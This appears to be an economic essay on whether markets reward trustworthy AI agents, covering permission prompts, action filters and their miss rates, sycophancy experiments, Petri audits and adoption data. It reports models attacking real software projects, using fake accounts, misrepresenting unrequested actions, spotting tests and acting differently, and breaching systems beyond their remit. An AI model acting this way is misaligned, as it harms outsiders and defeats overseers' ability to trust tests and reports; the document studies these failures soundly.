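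Computing power is harder to economise on. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extends the takeoff scenario used earlier to estimate the danger of racing. A developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Suppose it doubles safety research to 10%:

- If customers give up the extra 5 points, they lose a ninth of their computing power and nothing arrives later.
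- If capability research gives them up, it has a tenth less computing power. Its speed varies with the square root of computing power, so it slows by about 5%. The 18-month takeoff then lasts about 18.6 months, a delay of roughly 18 days.

A delay of eighteen days is short compared with the roughly three months by which the best open-weight model trails the leaders. Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power tied up in research. Gan finds that capability research is still the better place to take computing power from if it already uses more than about 64% of the total, because a cut of a given size then causes less delay. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing budget went to uses other than serving paying customers.

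In the scenario, a safety budget worth about two months of customer services, spent mostly early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. The square-root rule used to calculate the delay is also an assumption.

### How much supervision users actually keep

Asking the owner for permission is the most common safeguard on an agent, but it removes some of the autonomy the owner paid for. Many owners restore that autonomy by letting the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping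 in when something goes wrong.

People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The data come from one developer and are mostly about programming, so the results may not generalise to uses such as booking holidays.

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. It then tested how much protection approval gives by showing 1,053 paid testers, partway through a coding exercise, a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users were more careful with larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude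 Code proposed.

In the company's replacement, auto mode, another model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Business customers who adopted it also completed about 25% more code changes, although they may have differed from other customers in other ways.

In this case, a safeguard increased both safety and autonomy, but only because the approvals it replaced worked badly. The testers were not protecting their own code, and an owner might check more carefully. Anthropic itself advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

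### Saving the expensive safeguards for dangerous actions

Auto mode costs little because it examines most actions only briefly. The same idea could make much more expensive safeguards affordable. Suppose a safeguard makes an action ten times as expensive, perhaps because several independent models have to review it, and an agent uses it on 1% of actions. If an ordinary action costs 1, the average cost is

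0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09,

so the total rises by only 9%. Used on every action, the same safeguard would raise it by 900%. On this argument, a developer could afford very heavy precautions without being undercut by careless rivals.

Dangerous actions do seem to be rare. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The argument also requires an efficient way to recognise dangerous actions, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how well one system did this. The system first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions that this check flags. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

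The table applies those rates to the example, ignoring the cost of the filter itself.

| Filter | Actions sent to the safeguard | Rise in total cost | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0% | 9% | 0% |
| Quick check only | 9.3% | 84% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 1.2% | 11% | 17% |

The extra cost stays close to 9% only with the filter that misses 17% of dangerous actions. That miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

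If dangerous actions are rarer, at one in 10,000, the full filter raises nearly 50 false alarms for each dangerous action it catches. A model can review all of these alarms unaffected by boredom, but a human expert would soon be like the testers who had already clicked through 50 requests.

Filters have improved since those measurements. The safety firm Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and recommended changes, after which auto mode's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. However, a 7% miss rate is still poor protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly, and a filter that judges actions one at a time may miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking ones.

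A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by limiting in advance which dangerous actions an agent can take. Companies do this with people when they give a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. If an agent has no password for the payment system, nobody has to monitor it for unauthorised payments. This works well for money and databases, but it helps less with an agent that needs to send email or browse the web for almost everything it does.

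### When computing power gets cheaper

A developer with more computing power could spend it on safety, on performance or on both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out which it would choose under competition. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

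Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means a chance of 4 in 5. *A* and *B* measure how productive its spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance respond to computing power. θ is the size of the safety tax, which is positive if more capable systems are harder to make safe and negative if capability and safety improve together.

Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies *s*, the odds of safety, by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% when θ is 2. In that last case, a developer that doubled its spending on performance would have to quadruple its spending on safety to keep the odds steady. Among identical rivals, cheaper computing power therefore reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

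As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety is lower when rivals are evenly matched. A developer's chance of winning here is its share of total performance, so a 10% improvement raises it from 50% to 52.4% if two rivals perform equally well, but only from 90% to 90.8% if the developer is nine times as good as its rival. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that a small lead can be even worse for safety than a tie, because the trailing developer may sacrifice safety to catch up.

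This makes it risky to give a careful developer modest help, because its rival may respond by cutting corners, which can increase the combined danger. A subsidy large enough to end the contest makes a safe outcome almost certain in the model, though that assumes the winner gains nothing by going faster. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are observed patterns rather than proven results.

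The leading AI systems of late 2026 were only a few points apart on Artificial Analysis's index, so their developers are in the range where the model predicts the most pressure. But θ depends partly on customers. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it may be low or negative when the market counts only safe systems as good, and give self-driving cars as an example. Owners will think an agent performs badly if it leaks their passwords, but they may think it performs very well if it gets past a website's defences.

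### The tax on each property

Making an agent reliable and factually accurate appears to sacrifice almost no capability. Buyers already count both qualities as performance, and truthfulness tends to rise with capability. Reliability has improved slowly, which suggests that it still takes engineering effort. Flattery is easy to reduce, at least in small models, but a developer that reduces it might lose customers who enjoy it.

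Making an agent resistant to hijacking can require large or small sacrifices, depending on the developer's method. Crude defensive training can ruin an agent, but the best models of 2026 resisted nearly all the attacks in one test and were still among the most capable. The remaining burden is mostly the computing power and skilled work required.

Keeping an agent within its permissions leads to interruptions and blocked actions. Automated review has greatly reduced these in programming, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. A careful owner will probably still want to be asked before an agent makes a payment or emails a customer.

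Restraint toward outsiders does limit what an agent can do. An agent that respects a website's refusal sometimes can't finish its task, and better training can't remove that conflict. None of the experiments described here measured how often this happens, so the size of the loss is unknown. Auto mode's rules hinder the agent little, but they mostly protect the user's own data and systems, so they are weak evidence of how much protecting strangers would hinder it.

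Developers can add a stop button to an agent with little loss of capability, but it is unknown how much capability they would have to give up to make sure that a very capable agent never works around its owners. Chen and colleagues reduced power-seeking in a model with 3 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence about systems whose resistance to correction might be too subtle for any current test to detect.

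## Whether buyers can tell a trustworthy agent from one that looks it

A developer gets paid for making its agent trustworthy only if buyers can tell that it is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to describe what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one), but the buyer doesn't, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

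Suppose a trustworthy agent costs 70 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an untrustworthy one costs 30 and is worth 40. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most their average value. If a share *q* of the agents on sale is trustworthy, that average is

100*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 60*q*.

Sellers of trustworthy agents need at least 70, so they stay only if *q* is at least one half.

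| Share of agents that are trustworthy | Price buyers will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88 | Both kinds sell |
| 50% | 70 | Trustworthy sellers only break even |
| 40% | 64 | Trustworthy sellers leave, and the price falls to 40 |

In the last row, buyers would have paid 100 for a trustworthy agent, and sellers would have supplied one for 70. The market in the first row isn't stable either if sellers can choose which kind to make, because at a price of 88 a trustworthy agent earns its seller 18 and an untrustworthy one earns 58. Reputation can deter sellers from making untrustworthy agents, but if buyers seldom discover failures, it does so only when trustworthy agents sell at a high premium.

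A test can rescue the market even if it is far from perfect. Suppose a fraction *q* of agents are trustworthy and all of them pass, while each untrustworthy agent passes with probability *f*. Trustworthy agents then make up at least half of those that pass if *f* is no more than *q*/(1 − *q*). If only 20% of agents are trustworthy, *f* can be as high as 25%, so the test needs to catch only three in four untrustworthy agents.

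### Why a trial period proves little

A buyer can test an agent in a trial period, but serious mistakes may be too rare to show up in one. Of the two agents in the earlier example, one makes a serious mistake once in 200 tasks and the other once in 2,000. In a trial of 100 tasks, the worse agent has a 61% chance of making no serious mistake, compared with 95% for the better one. The buyer needs about 600 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the worse agent make a serious mistake. If an employee charges $6 to check each task, that trial costs $3,600, and the better agent still has a 26% chance of making a serious mistake during it.

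The agent may have changed by the time a buyer finishes testing it. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5. An office that checked ten tasks a day would need 60 days to finish a trial of 600 tasks. Maier adds that a seller can also change the quality of a model it hosts through settings the buyer never sees.

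Customers notice some changes quickly. Within a week of Opus 5's release, they complained that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. They would not have noticed so quickly if a rare failure had become ten times as common.

Large buyers can tell the difference more easily. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would see about 50 serious mistakes a day from the worse agent and five from the better one, if it recognises them as mistakes. A household with one assistant may never run enough tasks to know which kind it has.

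### Flattery and misplaced trust

Buyers who can't measure an agent's trustworthiness may go by how it treats them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people who described what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. However, experiments suggest that people don't reliably reward truthfulness.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Two more experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts. In the experiments that compared chatbot replies, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described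 it as objective, fair or honest. They also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise.

Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that models flatter. Knowing this seems to offer little protection. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery swayed their judgement just as much.

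These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one. Its 500 participants talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of them may have wanted company more than accuracy, in which case their choice was not a mistake.

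Naveed and Fain gave one OpenAI model different instructions and measured how it behaved and what people thought of it. The table shows three of the four versions they tested.

| Instruction to the model | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate after the user pressed for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

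Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. They rated the extreme flatterer about the same as the uninstructed model, even though it abandoned the truth far more readily. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed small differences. The participants also had little chance to catch a false answer, because the accuracy figures come from separate benchmarks.

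If these results hold more widely, a developer gains nothing by making an ordinary model more flattering but loses approval by making it more candid. They apply less directly to agents, since an owner can usually check whether a task, such as paying an invoice, was done. The risk is greater when the owner has only the agent's own report of its work to go by.

### What automated audits measure

A buyer who can't assess an agent without help could rely on an expert's tests, as car buyers rely on mechanics. The best-known automated test of a model's conduct is Petri. Rinehart cites falling misalignment scores on Petri as evidence that competition favours alignment. In Petri, an auditor model works from a short written scenario, playing the users and simulating the tools that the tested model encounters. A judge model then scores behaviours that Anthropic selected, including seeking power, resisting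 shutdown and completing a task as worded but not as intended.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model in 181 scenarios with two different auditors. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the 362 conversations, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scoring best. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. A buyer would want to know about this behaviour but would be very unlikely to discover it from a demonstration.

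Audit scores kept improving during 2026, though unevenly. In Anthropic's own audits, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 in June, and Opus 5 was the company's most aligned model to date in July. Mythos 5.1 then regressed slightly. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best audit scores of any model so far.

Buyers can use these scores to rank models, but not to work out a failure rate. The absolute score depends on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. For the January comparison, Anthropic also tested its own and OpenAI's models with step-by-step reasoning off by default, which may not match how a customer's agent runs.

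A developer can also improve an agent's behaviour in the scenarios it knows about and still miss harmful behaviour in others. Anthropic reported substantial progress on a test in which models had resorted to blackmail, but when its researchers explored a broader range of simulated workplaces, they found other harmful behaviour.

Anthropic built Petri, a tool it uses to grade the models it sells. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will regard the results as neutral. This makes the tool more independent, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios, get access to the model and decide what to publish.

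The launch announcement for Opus 5.5 names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, among the outsiders who tested the model before release. METR (2026) states that it had ten business days to run its capability tests and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary. It studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research and did not assess the model's alignment. METR discloses all of this, but a customer who sees only its name in the announcement could easily assume it had vouched for the model's behaviour.

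### Agents that recognise a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust while they ran. Language models have become able to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that this was making pre-release safety tests less reliable. In December, OpenAI reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

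The most detailed evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise against a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

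AISI then built 100 fully simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
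|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

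Two models scored zero, but one of them, GPT-5.5, mostly held back because the attack looked impractical, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. Anthropic's general audit had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 about the same in June, but here they scored 60% and 8%. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. Even so, a buyer comparing their audit results would have had no warning of a difference this large.

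The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they also flagged the exercise as a possible test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. Anthropic's replications of other incidents, summarised in *Deviant Machines* (2026), also show an improvement, but a much smaller one, with harmful actions in about 30% of runs for newer models and about 80% for Mythos 5.

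A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have carried out supply-chain attacks because it thought there was nobody to hurt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models, so newer models have not consistently behaved better.

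A model's answers about what it would do are not a reliable guide to how it will act. In replays of the July incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they told AISI, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than any other model for believing that its target was part of the exercise, and every invalid reason that AISI recorded favoured continuing the attack.

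It is uncertain how much test awareness matters outside such exercises. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models' awareness fell by a median of 47%, yet most models misbehaved about as often as before. Its report on Claude Sonnet 5 likewise found "only modest behavioral effects". But awareness has kept rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, without reporting whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

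In the lemons example, where 20% of agents were trustworthy, a test that let through 25% of untrustworthy agents was just good enough to keep the sellers who need 70 in the market. If untrustworthy agents recognise the test half the time and then behave perfectly, 62.5% of them pass. Trustworthy agents then make up only 29% of those that pass, so buyers will pay about 57 and those sellers leave.

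### How late the news arrives

If tests can't identify an untrustworthy agent, its record in use might eventually do so, but in 2026 outsiders often learned of incidents late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

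Another incident became public about eight months after it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during exercises that Anthropic had believed were offline. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and disclosed three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which it came across in August while assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic published that incident in September, then reported that a wider search of 481 million records had found nothing else as serious.

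AISI, by contrast, published its first report on the July hacking exercise within about a week. It had run the exercise itself and knew where to look. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then scanned around 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Some of these delays happened because nobody had noticed the failure, rather than because someone concealed it, but a customer choosing an agent in the meantime would not have known about the failure either way. Most of those affected were also outsiders, such as a health agency, a police department and a volunteer who maintains software, so customers had no bad experience of their own to learn from.

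### Whether candour pays

Developers can fairly reply that they published many of these cases themselves. OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and Anthropic published long analyses of its models' worst conduct. In its June report on Mythos 5, Anthropic had already warned customers that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to publish any of this.

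Economic theory gives one reason to expect disclosure to spread among developers. Suppose three developers have recorded 2, 10 and 40 serious incidents, and buyers know that each has kept count. If all three stay silent, buyers assume that each has had about 17, the average. The developer with 2 incidents gains by publishing its figure. Buyers then assume 25 for each of the other two, so the developer with 10 publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the remaining developer has the worst record.

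This argument fails if buyers don't know which developers have searched their records for incidents. A developer that never searched has nothing to disclose, and buyers can't tell its silence from a clean history. Anthropic found its fourth incident only when it reviewed its records a second time, and a less diligent company would have reported three. Counting published incidents can therefore make the more careful company look more dangerous. Requiring every developer to search and report would remove much of that disadvantage.

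There is little evidence on how people receive such disclosures. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to the firm's earlier coverage of Anthropic's July disclosure, whose headline includes the question "Real worry or marketing?" Disclosure also exposes a developer to criticism. cheema could question Anthropic's figures on test awareness only because Anthropic had published them, and Maier, who complains that outsiders can't check the launch figures for Opus 5.5, also calls the announcement clear and specific. A developer that had released neither document would have avoided both complaints. The Philadelphia police, however, objected to how long Anthropic took, which is a reason to disclose sooner.

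## What buyers have rewarded and punished so far

In 2026 Anthropic, which has built its public image around safety, overtook OpenAI in the number of American businesses paying for its products. Fortune headed part of a profile of the company "Safety leads to sales". This is the strongest market evidence for the view that buyers pay for trust, but Anthropic was also selling a very popular coding agent, so its sales could have risen for reasons unrelated to safety.

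### Anthropic's rise

The best public record of the change comes from Ramp, a company that handles card payments and invoices for American businesses. Its monthly AI Index counts a business as a developer's customer if it paid that developer anything during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 businesses. The figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *How did Anthropic do it?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and, for October, from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Where Ramp gave only the monthly change, the table shows the level calculated from it.

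| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Many of these businesses paid both companies rather than choosing between them. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product, so at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% paid both, or half of all AI buyers. In April, the same calculation gives at least 16.1%, or about a third of AI buyers. OpenAI's share also rose by eight percentage points between April and October, so Anthropic's later growth did not come from a fall in OpenAI's share.

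Customer counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that 1% of businesses in the sample account for 80% of its spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these are technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. They run enough tasks to measure an agent's failure rate themselves, which most buyers can't do.

Some of the evidence suggests that buyers reward reputation. Early in 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time business buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, even though Ramp considered OpenAI's Codex roughly as good as Claude Code and cheaper. Anthropic also could not supply all the computing power its customers wanted. When a seller charges more for a similar product and still runs out, buyers may be paying extra for its reputation. It is unclear what that reputation is for, but Kharazian guessed that Claude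 had become "cool" and that choosing it had started to signal identity, like the colour of a message bubble on an iPhone.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies. The executives consistently attributed Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis to rapid gains in capability since late 2024. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were running its newest models, which suggests that they chose it for performance. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* likewise attributes Claude Code's spread to its ability to reason through many steps of a software project. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mostly credits the company's early decision to focus on business customers.

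Investors in the two companies have published most of the other figures, and each investor found its own company in the lead. Menlo Ventures (2025), which owns a stake in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business use, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. Wang and colleagues, who work for a16z, which owns a stake in OpenAI, reported in January 2026 that 78% of large companies used OpenAI's models in finished products, against 44% for Anthropic. Both results could be accurate, because Menlo's survey included startups and a16z's did not.

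The strongest survey evidence for the trust explanation comes from Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024). Among businesses that switched to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. The last two are both forms of capability, so if few businesses chose both, far more businesses switched for capability than for security and safety. Corporate buyers also often use "security" to mean protection of their own data, which is only one part of trustworthiness. By the following summer, Menlo had concluded from a survey of 150 technical leaders that performance determines the choice of supplier, according to its announcement in BigDATAwire (2025).

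Businesses that buy finished AI applications often do not choose the model inside, because the application's maker chooses it. In its December report, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that more than half of business spending on AI in 2025 went to such applications.

SpaceXAI's growth is harder to reconcile with a market that rewards safety. Its Grok 4 model did badly in Petri's audits. Fewer than 2% of businesses in Ramp's sample paid the company in February 2026, but 6.3% did by October, after a gain of 2.2 points in a single month, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian attributes the growth to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and a great deal of computing power. The company started from a small base, and its newer models may behave better than Grok 4 did, but its poor safety record did not prevent it from growing faster than any other company in the market.

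Buyers may treat trust as a minimum requirement, ruling out suppliers they consider unsafe and then choosing the most capable of the rest. Developers would then have to reach an acceptable standard but would gain little by going beyond it. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy AI from an existing supplier when they could, citing trust along with easier integration and purchasing. About 80% were comfortable using a model hosted by its developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. The idea of a minimum requirement fits the figures better than the idea that each improvement in safety brings in more customers, though none of the surveys tested it directly.

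### Asset and burden in a share filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026 so that it could sell shares to the public. The filing describes the company as a public benefit corporation and connects this structure to its commitment to safety. Such a corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly. An investor who believes that buyers pay for trust could read the structure as a promise that protects the brand.

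*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns that its positions on safety could bring selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that their abilities may grow faster than its capacity to develop and test safeguards. These statements come from the section on risks, where a company would not be expected to present safety as a selling point. The admission that success depends on capability is more informative, because it indicates what Anthropic thinks it must sell.

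In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal business. He also thinks its plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, which is close to the premise of the racing models.

A safety measure may already have lost Anthropic some sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers slow by its earlier standards. He blames several unpopular models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and a safety rule requiring Anthropic to retain customers' data from their use of Claude Fable, even where it had promised not to. Some people also blame seasonal variation, and nobody has separated the effect of the rule from that of the unpopular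 models.

Developers also compete to have their safeguards interrupt customers less. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted two launches. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions.

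The effect on safety depends on which interruptions disappeared. Suppose a filter stops 100 requests a day, of which five are dangerous. If a better filter stops 15, including all five, customers see 85% fewer interruptions and outsiders are just as safe. If the developer instead makes the old filter less sensitive to get the same reduction, some of the dangerous requests get through. Customers would notice the same improvement either way, so their purchases would reward both changes equally.

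### When buyers choose the cheaper model

A market that valued trust highly would be slow to adopt cheap models from suppliers that governments call a security risk. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies valued the models for their low price, good performance and ease of customisation.

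Payment data suggest the shift is smaller than the complaint implies. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that open-source models from all countries account for about 1% of AI spending by businesses in Ramp's sample. That share understates their use because it excludes companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, and because a cheaper model produces more text per dollar. If open models cost a tenth as much per unit of text, 1% of spending buys about 9% of the text.

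Open models may matter more for their effect on prices than for their market share. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which limit what large carriers can charge even on routes where few people fly with the low-cost airlines. The average price of AI output in Ramp's data fell 21% in one month in autumn 2026. Open models could therefore reduce the premium a careful developer can charge for its reputation without taking many of its customers.

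Businesses that have used AI for longer spend a larger share of their AI budget on expensive models. Models priced above $15 per million units of output account for 25% of a business's AI spending in the month after it first spends $100 on AI, and 64% by the 21st month. Some of that rise may come from the least committed businesses dropping out, but the rise would be hard to explain if buyers saw all models as interchangeable and chose only on price.

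Security concerns can also favour either closed or open models. Over a third of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed preferred closed models, partly for data security. But a company that runs an open model on its own servers can keep all its data in-house, so it may feel safer with a Chinese model than with an American service that stores its requests. The House chairs were concerned about risks to the country, of which an individual buyer bears only a small part.

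### Handing over the keys

Personal agents carry more risk for an individual, since people may connect them to their email and other accounts. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse by 21 October, about six weeks after its launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). US regulators fined Meta $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' privacy, so a reputation for care is unlikely to explain the sign-ups. However, Meta can advertise a new product to billions of existing users, and people can set up an account without connecting a bank login to it.

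OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, spread in early 2026 without marketing from any large company. Programmers starred its code more than 100,000 times on GitHub within weeks, while security researchers warned that it exposed users' passwords and messages. Its enthusiasts often had the technical skill to understand those warnings, but many still wanted an agent that could act freely for them. Some limited the danger by running it on a separate computer.

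Businesses seem to have moved more cautiously. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when companies use AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh (14.3%) of the week's use. Its share instead fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work.

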